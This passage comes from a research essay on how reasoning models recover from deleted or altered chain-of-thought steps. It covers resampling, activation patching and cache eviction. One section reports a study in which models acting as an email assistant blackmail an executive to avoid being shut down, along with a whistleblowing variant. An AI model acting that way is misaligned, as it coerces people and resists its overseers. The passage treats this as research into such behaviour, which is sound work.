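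Some of these methods don't even remove every copy. Each layer of a model has several KV heads, parallel parts that store their own keys and values for every token. Many programs save memory by discarding tokens separately for each head, so a token disappears completely only if every head drops it. *Random Attention* tested this by planting statements such as "Let zq = 4729" in math traces and asking for the value 1,536 tokens later, after the program had trimmed the cache 15 times. When the model couldn't state the value outright, the experimenters measured how much it still favoured it:

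$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{some copies}} - \log p_{\text{no copies}}}{\log p_{\text{all copies}} - \log p_{\text{no copies}}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives the planted value. R is 0 if the surviving copies don't help and 1 if they help as much as a full set. The model could still use the value as long as some heads still had it.

Random values are useful for testing memory because the model can't recompute them. If a model correctly reports a random number such as 4729 after the deletion, a copy must have survived somewhere. Correctly reporting the product of 14 and 6 as 84 doesn't show this, because the model can multiply them again.

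If a model re-derives a deleted result, the calculation should appear in the text it writes afterward. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports that models tend to recompute a result when the program has discarded it from the cache. With a trimming method called R-KV, they wrote 40% more than usual when the cache could hold 4,096 entries and 69% more when it could hold 2,048. Some of the extra text may be aimless, because 32% of the attempts with the larger cache and 56% with the smaller one ran until they hit the length limit. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the new text repeats the missing calculation.

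A repeated calculation doesn't prove that the model had lost the result. In one *MEMENTO* trace, Qwen3-32B had to find every whole-number step size that lets a sequence starting at 4 reach both 24 and 34. Its first summary listed 1, 2, 5 and 10. According to its last summary, it derived the same four numbers again by another method, apparently as a check.

| Test | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
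| Rebuild the cache from the visible text | Accuracy falls | The old vectors were probably helping |
| Plant a random value, then delete it | The model can still report it | A copy survives in the text or the cache |
| Remove every visible copy of a result and rebuild the cache | The model writes the calculation again and recovers | Re-derivation |
| Do the same, and make the model answer at once | The model still recovers | It can work the answer out internally from what is left |
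| Also delete the facts that the result depends on | The model no longer recovers | It had been deriving the result from those facts |

The file task did not include deleting both the old reasoning and the early messages about the locks. That test would show how much the agent relies on its notes when it has no record to go back to.

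## Removed sentences that the model writes again

If a model re-derives a deleted step, its answer may not change even if the step was essential. To test whether the model needed the step, an experimenter needs traces in which the model doesn't write it again.

The usual method is resampling. The experimenter cuts a trace at a chosen sentence, has the model write many continuations, and compares the answers. The continuations differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

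### The chance of success given a partial trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use resampling to follow a model's chance of success through a trace. They call this chance the potential:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};\, x) = P(y = y^* \mid x,\, c_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, c_{<t} is the trace up to point t, y is the model's answer and y* is the correct one. They estimated it from 128 continuations at each point, mainly on AIME problems that a model solves only some of the time.

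A sharp rise in the chance of success marks a step that most attempts get wrong or never reach. Across six models, 36–62% of successful traces contained such a rise, and 5–41% contained a sharp fall, typically where the model tried an approach that led nowhere. Some rises come at steps a person might not expect. In one problem about a walk with a coffee stop, a Qwen 2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which barely raised its chance of success. The sharp rise came when it put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop.

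A flat stretch means that the model can reliably produce the step again, but the model may still have to write it, as Bachmann and colleagues point out using the example of a long multiplication. For a capable model, the potential of the pens trace would be close to 100% throughout, whether or not the model needs to write 84.

Reasoning already in the text seems to matter as memory mainly when the model can't re-derive it. Given as little as the first 20% of a trace by Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B solved AIME problems that it had previously failed. The smallest model in von Recum's tests gained little from a stronger model's reasoning, but it could already solve the problems in those tests.

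### Comparing continuations with and without a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find which sentences of a trace affect the answer. They chose ten competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it.

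In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). The model's chance of success fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped at the thirteenth, where it switched to a plan of converting the number to decimal first.

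Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence, as in many of the experiments described earlier, doesn't show the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because that sentence only introduces the conversion, which the model has not yet done. More generally, calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while the most important sentences with resampling were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about the current one. Once the model has a plan, it will usually do the calculations that follow from it, so removing one of them changes little.

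Resampling can also show how one sentence affects whether another appears. In a trace about the page numbers of a book, the model undercounted the digit 4 by one and wrote that the total was 187. That sentence made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck part of the count later. The later remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made several checks about 25 to 32 points more likely. Whether a model catches its own mistake can therefore depend on what it writes after making it.

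Continuations that start before a sentence S often begin with a sentence much like it, and these reveal little about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations whose first new sentence, T, differs in meaning from S. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use the same measure, called counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

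A is the answer when the sentence stays, A′ is the answer when the model writes something else in its place, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions of answers are:

$$D_{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A sentence's importance is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It doesn't indicate direction, so a sentence that helps and one that harms can have the same importance.

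### When the content comes back later

This filter looks at only one sentence. A model can open with something different and write the removed content three sentences later. Macar and colleagues handle this by removing the content repeatedly:

1. Cut the trace at the target sentence and generate a continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same content, cut the trace there and generate again.
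4. Stop when no sentence in the continuation is close enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A sentence's resilience is the number of times the model writes its content again after it is removed. For example, if a plan in sentence 10 is removed, reappears in sentence 14, is removed again, reappears in sentence 21, and does not reappear after a third removal, its resilience is 2.

The traces from which the content has disappeared provide a stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

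$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

The only change is the condition, which now requires every later sentence to differ from S.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model's trace contains a plan, and that 80 of 100 continuations are correct when the experimenter keeps the plan. When the experimenter cuts the trace just before the plan, 40 of 100 new continuations begin with the same plan, and 32 of those are correct. Another 45 begin differently but come to the plan later, and 36 of those are correct. The other 15 never contain the plan, and only 3 are correct.

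| Continuations counted | Number | Correct | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan kept | 100 | 80% | (baseline) |
| Plan removed, all continuations | 100 | 71% | 0.02 |
| Plan removed, first new sentence differs | 60 | 65% | 0.06 |
| Plan removed, content never returns | 15 | 20% | 0.83 |

The last value is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83. The plan looks almost irrelevant across all the continuations, because the model usually writes it again. Most of the correct answers after the cut come from re-derivation.

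The strict measure has its own weakness because it selects traces by what happened after the cut. In some of the 15 continuations without the plan, the model might have misread the problem. The misreading would then explain both the missing plan and the wrong answer, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the plan. This bias is worse for a result such as 84, since nearly every correct trace will contain it somewhere. Cutting repeatedly helps produce more traces without the content but doesn't remove the bias.

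### Plans in a staged blackmail scenario

The main results of *Thought Branches* concern decisions rather than correct answers. In the experiment, a model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the inbox that an executive will shut it down at 5 pm and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Another model classified the outcomes, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

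Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds in all four models, and its absence left the outcomes almost unchanged, with an importance of only about 0.001–0.003. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and the absence of their content had much larger effects. Ordinary counterfactual importance did not show this contrast because its scores were roughly similar for all sentence types.

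The planning result is less surprising than it sounds because many of these sentences propose the blackmail itself, for example by suggesting an email that threatens to expose the affair. A trace without such a proposal is unlikely to end in blackmail, just as a trace that never reaches 15 is unlikely to give 15 as its answer. The finding about self-preservation is more informative because it could easily have turned out differently. Macar and colleagues present it as a null result and don't rule out that self-preservation plays a role inside the model without affecting the text.

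The study's method shows that deleting a sentence only once can make very different sentences look equally unimportant. We don't know whether the same ranking holds for steps in a calculation, because the study tested inserted sentences in mathematics but did not test resilience there.

### Sentences from the model and sentences from elsewhere

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserted sentences could steer a model away from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's trace or a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they resampled at the chosen position until the model produced one with the intended meaning.

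On-policy sentences had much larger effects on the outcome than off-policy sentences, which had little effect. Some kinds of on-policy sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at the most important positions or at random ones.

The table gives percentages for the model's first reactions, judged from the 128 characters after each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model referred to the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

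| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Math: ignored | Math: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

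In the blackmail scenario, even handwritten sentences changed the model's plan about 65% of the time, almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly changed how often the model blackmailed someone. The model most likely departed from its plan for a line or two and then returned to it, which is the behaviour that resilience measures.

The mathematics columns, from an appendix that repeats the insertions on MATH problems, do not fit the main result. On these problems, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. However, the immediate effect, scored separately from 0 to 5, was larger for resampled sentences (3.84) than for handwritten ones (3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a sentence the model did not write can be effective. They discuss only the immediate reactions in these tests, not how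 often the final answer changed. The claim that on-policy edits have larger effects is therefore well supported for the two staged scenarios, but not for recovering correct answers.

### Why an edit may have no effect

On-policy sentences had more effect than off-policy edits in the staged scenarios, which suggests a problem for experiments that plant errors. In slides on *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak effect of off-policy edits to models ignoring or overwriting them as "not me" or "not relevant". If so, a null effect can understate how much the original step mattered. If a model still answers 15 after 14 × 6 = 94 is planted in its reasoning, it may not need the product, or it may have ignored the planted line because it looked out of place, even though it relies on the correct product when its reasoning is unedited.

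Recent evidence favours the "not relevant" explanation over the "not me" explanation. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four large open models and asked the models to identify the altered ones. The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that someone might have changed the trace. A warning made them only slightly better in most tests, even when the second half of the trace was missing. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own.

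Irrelevant steps were the exception. When told that one had been inserted, the models located it in 42.5–89.5% of MMLU-Pro traces, compared with a few percent for a deleted or paraphrased step. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the text before it, detection fell well below chance. A planted arithmetic error is more like this kind of step than like an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia, so models probably don't recognize most planted errors as someone else's. They could still react to an unusual sentence without being able to report it, as they do when they write "Wait" after a correct step by another model.

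The content of the sentences may also explain part of the difference. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere, while the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" referred to a specific idea in the line before it, that the executive's lover might have his passcode. A specific objection should have more effect than a vague one, regardless of who writes it. Macar and colleagues partly addressed this by having an AI agent compose sentences with access to the probabilities that the model assigned to the words. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones, so high probability alone does not explain the difference.

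Off-policy edits can also make a step look more important than it is. When irrelevant text replaces a step in a long trace, the text itself can harm the model's performance, so the harm is weak evidence of what the original step contributed. To measure a step's contribution, experimenters should therefore compare it with alternatives the model might have written itself.

### Influence spread over many sentences

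Removing one sentence at a time can miss an influence that is spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. They picked 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

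The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. The hint's influence therefore remained in the text after the hint was deleted. Deleting any one sentence would have removed only a little of that influence, so an experimenter who tested the sentences separately might have concluded that none of them mattered.

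### Thresholds, noise and cost

All these measures depend on deciding when two sentences have the same content. The researchers convert each sentence into a vector with a small language model and compare the vectors. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for the dataset, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. About half of the pairs therefore count as different, however alike the sentences are. The comparison also works poorly for arithmetic. "14 × 6 = 84" and "14 × 6 = 94" differ by one digit and would probably count as the same content, although recovery experiments study exactly this kind of difference.

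Calculations are also difficult because the model usually writes nearly the same one when it resamples, so few of the 100 continuations count as different. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different continuations. The method is therefore least precise for the kind of step that experimenters most often corrupt. *Thought Anchors* also leaves open how much error correction affects its scores, and *Thought Branches* introduced resilience partly to address this.

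Restarting a model from a cut trace also adds some noise. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) compared continuations from the model's original cached vectors with continuations from vectors rebuilt from the same text. The two should match, but small rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Matteson estimated the effects of single tokens from at most 16 continuations per alternative. Among the estimates that showed any effect, rebuilding the vectors switched 34–49% between positive, negative and zero, and repeating the same request switched 9–23%. The errors roughly cancelled out on average, so comparisons across many sentences should be much more reliable than a claim about one word. They disappeared with software that does the arithmetic in a fixed order.

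Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling each sentence 100 times takes about 14,400 continuations per trace, or roughly 30 million tokens if the continuations are as long as the text they replace. Measuring resilience requires further rounds of resampling for every sentence that the model writes again. This is why *Thought Anchors* covers only ten problems, while studies that damage a trace once and count correct answers can cover hundreds.

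## What happens inside the model when a step is altered

When a model silently recovers from an altered step, its text doesn't show where the correct number came from, so some researchers also alter the model's internal vectors to find out.

### Activation patching

At each layer, a model has a vector for each token, called an activation or hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector, and the final version determines the next token. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another, as Kudo and colleagues did with their puzzles.

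*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the model answers correctly in one run and incorrectly in another because the input was altered. In the pens trace, the model might write 75 after "84 − 9 =" and 85 after "94 − 9 =". The researcher repeats the second run but, at one layer, replaces the vector for 94 with the vector for 84 from the first run. If the model now writes 75, the copied vector contained the information needed for the subtraction. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the number affects the answer. The researcher can also do the reverse and put the vector for a wrong number into an otherwise correct run.

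### A number that appears twice

Kang and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. They produced 256 traces with identical wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and then continues:

- 111 + 400 = 511
- 511 + 30 = 541
- 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the sum twice more, as a conclusion and in a reminder of what to output.

The first experiment changed one number in the text and checked only the next result. For example, if 511 in the second line becomes 611, a model that uses the altered number will write 641. Averaged over five steps, the next result reflected the change 39.3% of the time. When the 546 at the end of the third line was changed, the model copied the wrong sum into its conclusion only about half the time.

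Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half the model had determined its answer independently of the trace. This doesn't follow, because the model could have redone the addition from "541 + 5", which still appeared right before the altered sum.

Another test in the paper's appendix is more informative. The trace contains 511 twice, as the result of one addition and the start of the next. It also contains 111 + 400 twice, because it splits up 435 before adding. The table shows how often the next result, normally 541, changed to match the alteration.

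| Altered text | Followed the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |
| First 511 and both copies of 111 + 400 | 19.5% |
| Second 511 and both copies of 111 + 400 | 58.8% |

When both copies of 511 were wrong, the model always used the wrong value, which is clear memory use because it could have worked out the right one from the question. The sum at the end of the trace gave similar results. Altering only the last statement of the sum never changed the answer to the user, while altering the last two statements changed it 99.2% of the time.

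When the two copies of 511 differed, the model usually used the one that fitted the question. Kang and colleagues suggest that it already had the final sum and worked out the intermediate sum from it. It could also have added 111 and 400 again. The model processed the altered text from scratch, so it used no vectors computed before the change.

The percentages count only the most probable next number. At most steps, the original and altered results both had some probability, so the model seems to combine several sources rather than use only one.

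### What the model writes next

In the second experiment, Kang and colleagues altered each trace at 12 positions and let the model finish the trace after each alteration, which gave 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them, and two people labelled 60.

| Continuation | Hand labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
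| An added step cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| The working stays wrong but the answer is right | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one continuation of the third kind, the planted text started to calculate 252 + 175 by writing 252 + 500. The model then subtracted 325 and reached the correct sum, 427.

Kang and colleagues regard the last two kinds as justifications of an answer the model already had. Some of these cases are not silent recoveries, because the labelling rules included cases where the model mentioned the error later. In the paper's example of wrong working with a right answer, the model gives the correct sum and then writes that it should recalculate.

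Claude agreed with the human labels in 57 of the 60 cases, but only after the researchers had used those same cases to adjust its instructions. The 60 cases also came from only five sums, so the hand-labelled percentages are rough.

Even an explicit correction doesn't show how the model found the error. It might reject 112 + 100 = 812 because it checked the addition, or because 812 conflicts with a final answer it has already worked out.

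### Altering one layer at a time

In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues used activation patching. They left the text unchanged and replaced the vector for the second 511 at a single layer. The replacement came from the trace of a different sum, in which the number at that position was correct.

Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly made the next result follow the change. Earlier and later patches mostly left it at 541.

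Late patches have little effect because the information has already moved to other tokens. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, observed this movement by replacing vectors from a model's run on a damaged prompt with those from an undamaged run. In a small ten-layer model that continues number sequences, patching a damaged position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. A few layers later, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all the effect came from patching the position where the model produces its answer. Larger language models showed the same shift.

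The weak effect of early patches is more surprising. Kang and colleagues propose that the first few layers compare the number with its context and mark it as suspect. A vector inserted from layer 5 onwards would avoid this check. To test this, they subtracted a direction that other researchers had found to control backtracking and that they interpret as "doubt". This raised the share of results that followed an altered number in the text from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between altered and unaltered vectors was almost unrelated to the doubt direction, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

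The layer results have another possible explanation. A vector from the middle of the model also reflects the text before the number, as the cached vectors in *MEMENTO* do. The patches at layers 5 to 19 may have been more effective because they brought in more of the other sum, whether or not the model checks for errors in its early layers.

### Freezing the attention weights

The fourth experiment tested more directly whether the model shifts its attention away from an altered number. An alteration normally affects both the attention weights w, which set how much each earlier token contributes, and the values v. Kang and colleagues recorded the weights from 20 other sums with unaltered traces, then imposed them on the altered traces:

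$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}^{\text{unaltered}}\, v_j^{\text{altered}}$$

As a control, they did the same with weights from altered traces of the other sums. The table gives the results for the second 511.

| Source of the attention weights | Next result followed the change |
|---|---|
| The altered trace itself | 21.1% |
| Unaltered traces of other sums | 73.3% |
| Altered traces of other sums | 14.7% |

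When given the weights from ordinary runs, the model usually did use the altered number. Imposing weights from another sum can't by itself explain this, because the control did not make the model use the altered number more often. The alteration must therefore have changed where the model took its information from.

The results are less consistent for other steps. Imposing weights from unaltered traces generally increased the model's use of altered numbers, but when the model had to state its conclusion, imposing weights from either altered or unaltered traces reduced it. In the first addition, weights from altered traces often made the model write a wrong number that was neither the original nor the altered result.

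### Does an edit switch the model to another route?

Kang and colleagues conclude that altering a step can change the process being measured. A model may calculate with 511 in an ordinary run but use something else once the number looks wrong. A low rate of following altered steps would then underestimate how much the model uses its written steps. Off-policy edits carry the same risk.

The frozen weights and the 100% result for two matching copies both support this conclusion. It is less clear that the model has two separate mechanisms, because a single rule, such as using a number if it fits the context and recalculating it otherwise, could produce the same results. A model can ignore an altered step and still depend on the original, which matters for interpreting recovery.

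Three-digit addition makes it easy for a model to reach the answer without its written steps. Kang and colleagues chose the task partly because the model might not need those steps, but they don't report its accuracy when given only the question. With no special instructions, the model stated the sum without any meaningful steps, so it can probably do most of these sums directly. The experiment therefore can't show how often models switch to another method on problems where the written steps are necessary.

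The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on long multiplication did need its trace. When it ignored an altered number, the most common reason was that the step was easy, such as multiplying by 1. This suggests that switching depends on how easily the model can replace the altered result. Kang and colleagues expect switching on harder problems too, since each step may still be easy. A model that can't solve a long problem directly might well redo one addition without writing it down.

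The results also vary with the model and the format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed altered numbers much more often on similar sums. When GPT-OSS-20B added column by column, it either almost always followed the change or almost never did, for most steps. The 39.3% average is therefore not a general estimate of how much reasoning models depend on their steps.

### Earlier work on self-repair

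Researchers had already seen models compensate for damage to their internal parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled, or "ablated", one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from a different prompt.

When McGrath and colleagues disabled a layer that supported the correct answer, a later attention layer often increased its support. Late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers warn that a part may be important even if disabling it has little effect.

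*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation across model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied in strength. Some of it may be a side effect of how layers normally interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer added in ordinary runs. The cancellation is stronger when the previous layer contributes more. Disabling a layer should therefore also reduce the cancellation that follows it, and that reduction could look like repair.

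Kang and colleagues see their result as an extension of this work, with two differences. A single wrong number in the text can trigger the change, without anyone disabling part of the model. The change also affects whether the written steps describe how the model reached its answer.

### Correct answers from incorrect traces

Patching can also test whether a trace's hidden states contain what the model needs to solve a problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve GSM8K problems with a trace, and also gave them the same questions with an instruction to answer without showing any steps. They copied one token's vector from the trace into the end of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

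| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked for the answer alone | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with a trace | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Even when Llama's original trace had reached a wrong answer, a patch worked on all but six problems. In one problem where a patch worked, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to calculate the total. The original trace multiplied 200 by 0.145 and reached 229. After Mehrafarin and colleagues copied the vector for the word "find" from that trace, the model calculated 290 pears and gave the correct answer, 490.

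The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried every token of the trace at about half the layers. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama had about 65,000 successful patches, or 650 per problem. Depending on the layer, 18–33% of its patches succeeded, so there must have been roughly 2,000 or more attempts per problem. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

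$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Even if only one patch in 400 works, 2,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. The actual attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a success somewhere in the trace is weak evidence. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and it was well above Llama's accuracy without a patch.

The patches also didn't necessarily contain the solution. Llama answered correctly 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it wrote only an answer, little better than without a patch. Because the question was still in the prompt, many patches may have worked by making the model reason in writing despite its instructions, which would be re-derivation, as in the example of the pears.

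Patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded more often than those from the last, and verbs worked better than the results of calculations, which also fits this explanation. We would expect the opposite if the vectors mainly carried finished answers. But late tokens worked better than early ones when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, so some of them probably contained an answer or something close to it.

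To check whether the content of the vectors mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% still worked. This rules out simple disruption as the main cause. It doesn't show whether the original patches supplied a solution or a tendency to reason step by step, because a random vector contains neither. Vectors from the trace of a different problem are a better control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that these vectors also helped somewhat on 32 word problems, so at least part of the benefit can come from something that isn't specific to the problem.

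### Information that is present but not used

A probe can show that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the model's output depends on it in an ordinary run. Mehrafarin and colleagues show more than a probe could, because the model itself produced a correct answer from the copied vector. But it did so in a different run from the one the vector came from. When the original trace ended in a wrong answer, whatever useful information it contained had not been enough to produce a correct one.

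Kang and colleagues warn that a patch can activate a route the model doesn't normally use. Patching can therefore overestimate a hidden state's importance, while altering a single copy of a number can underestimate it.

Yuan and colleagues used patching to test whether the internal signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect traces affects the reasoning. They took problems that a model solved only some of the time and put hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. This lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 35% and left a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 33%. Using an equal mix of the old and new states reduced accuracy to 0% in the smaller model and 7% in the larger one. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it.

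That conclusion is stronger than the patching result supports. Accuracy of 0% suggests that the foreign vectors disrupted the model's writing altogether, which would hide any benefit from the information they contained. A patch that produces a specific answer the researcher predicted is much better evidence that the model uses the patched information, because disruption alone would rarely make GPT-OSS-20B write exactly 641 instead of 541.

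## Where the ability to recover comes from

In most of the experiments so far, researchers damaged a trace that a trained model was using. These experiments measure how well models recover but can't show how they learned to do so. To study that, researchers usually alter the traces a model is trained on, then let it solve new problems without changing what it writes.

The two designs are easy to confuse because the same damage can appear in both. Suppose a trace for the pens problem contains the line 14 × 6 = 31. A model continuing that trace has to correct the error, work around it or follow it. A model trained on the trace as one of thousands of examples may learn only that such problems need a multiplication. When it later writes its own trace, it may well give 14 × 6 as 84.

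Shuffling a reasoning trace can therefore have very different effects depending on whether a model reads the trace or trains on it. Models could still read off the answers after Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of finished competition traces. But in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on traces with shuffled steps ended up no better than before the training. A model can find an answer in text that is out of order, but training on shuffled steps teaches it to write steps in the wrong order.

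### Mistakes followed by corrections

People usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so ordinary text contains few errors followed by immediate corrections. In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what models learn when such examples are common by training models from scratch on math problems generated by a program. The arithmetic was easy, and the hard part was choosing what to calculate next. The typical mistake was to start on a quantity before working out the quantities it depended on.

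Ye and colleagues began with models that had seen only correct solutions. After a very small adjustment, such a model could detect with 99% accuracy whether the quantity it had just named was ready to calculate, but the rate was only about 60% when the model had made a mistake. A program then deleted each sentence that the detector flagged, and the model tried again. This raised accuracy on hard problems only from 78% to 80%.

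Next, the researchers put mistakes into the training data. Before a correct step, the program sometimes named a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a marker for going back. When each step had a 50% chance of such a mistake, accuracy on the hard problems rose to about 94%. These models had seen fewer problems than the others, because the total amount of training text was the same. They also didn't fill their own solutions with mistakes. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

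Adding the corrections later was much less effective. Ye and colleagues took models that had learned from correct solutions and fine-tuned them on data that included corrections, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all the weights worked, but it needed about as much data as the original training.

This is good evidence that correcting a mistake is a separate skill from detecting one, and that models can learn it from examples. But the mistakes in these examples were unusually harmless. The model named the wrong quantity and went back before calculating anything with it, whereas in most recovery experiments it has to deal with a plausible wrong number such as 94. The examples may also have taught the models which quantities couldn't be calculated yet, so that they made fewer mistakes.

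### Self-correction before reasoning training

Models can pick up some ability to correct errors from ordinary text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 versions of the OLMo-2 models, which differed in size and in how much pretraining they had received. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it to follow instructions or reason at length. In this study, the researchers damaged the reasoning at test time.

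Another model put small errors into correct solutions so that they led to wrong answers. The researchers then added the word "Wait," and let each version continue. One 7-billion-parameter model, after only 38 billion tokens of training, wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and started solving the problem again.

There were 240 combinations of model version and dataset. In 231 of them, the model recovered from at least one planted error, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. Recovery from planted errors became more common with more pretraining. The researchers also compared "Wait," with two alternatives, adding nothing and adding "Wait, I made a mistake". On one set of math problems, they could describe accuracy after "Wait," as a mixture:

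$$A_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot A_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot S_{\text{nothing}}$$

Here e is the share of continuations that explicitly acknowledged an error, A_mistake is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake" was added, and S_nothing is the rate of silent recovery when nothing was added. A model that acknowledged the error unprompted did about as well as one given that sentence. Much of the difficulty with planted errors therefore seems to be noticing them.

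These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning creates self-correction from nothing. They are weaker evidence of how capable the early models were, because a combination counted if it had a single success among as many as 9,070 altered problems. The study also treats every correct answer as a sign of reflection, but a model with more pretraining will solve more problems even if it doesn't reflect more.

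The models had more difficulty correcting their own errors, partly because the researchers used only questions that every version of a given size had got wrong. On GSM8K, the logarithm of pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with the rate at which models acknowledged their own errors, but only 0.26 with the rate at which they reached the right answer. As in Ye's experiments, the models learned to detect errors more easily than to correct them.

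### Planted mistakes and a model's own

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach self-correction by fine-tuning. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, which learn to return to the middle of the lane when training deliberately moves them away from it. They tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku.

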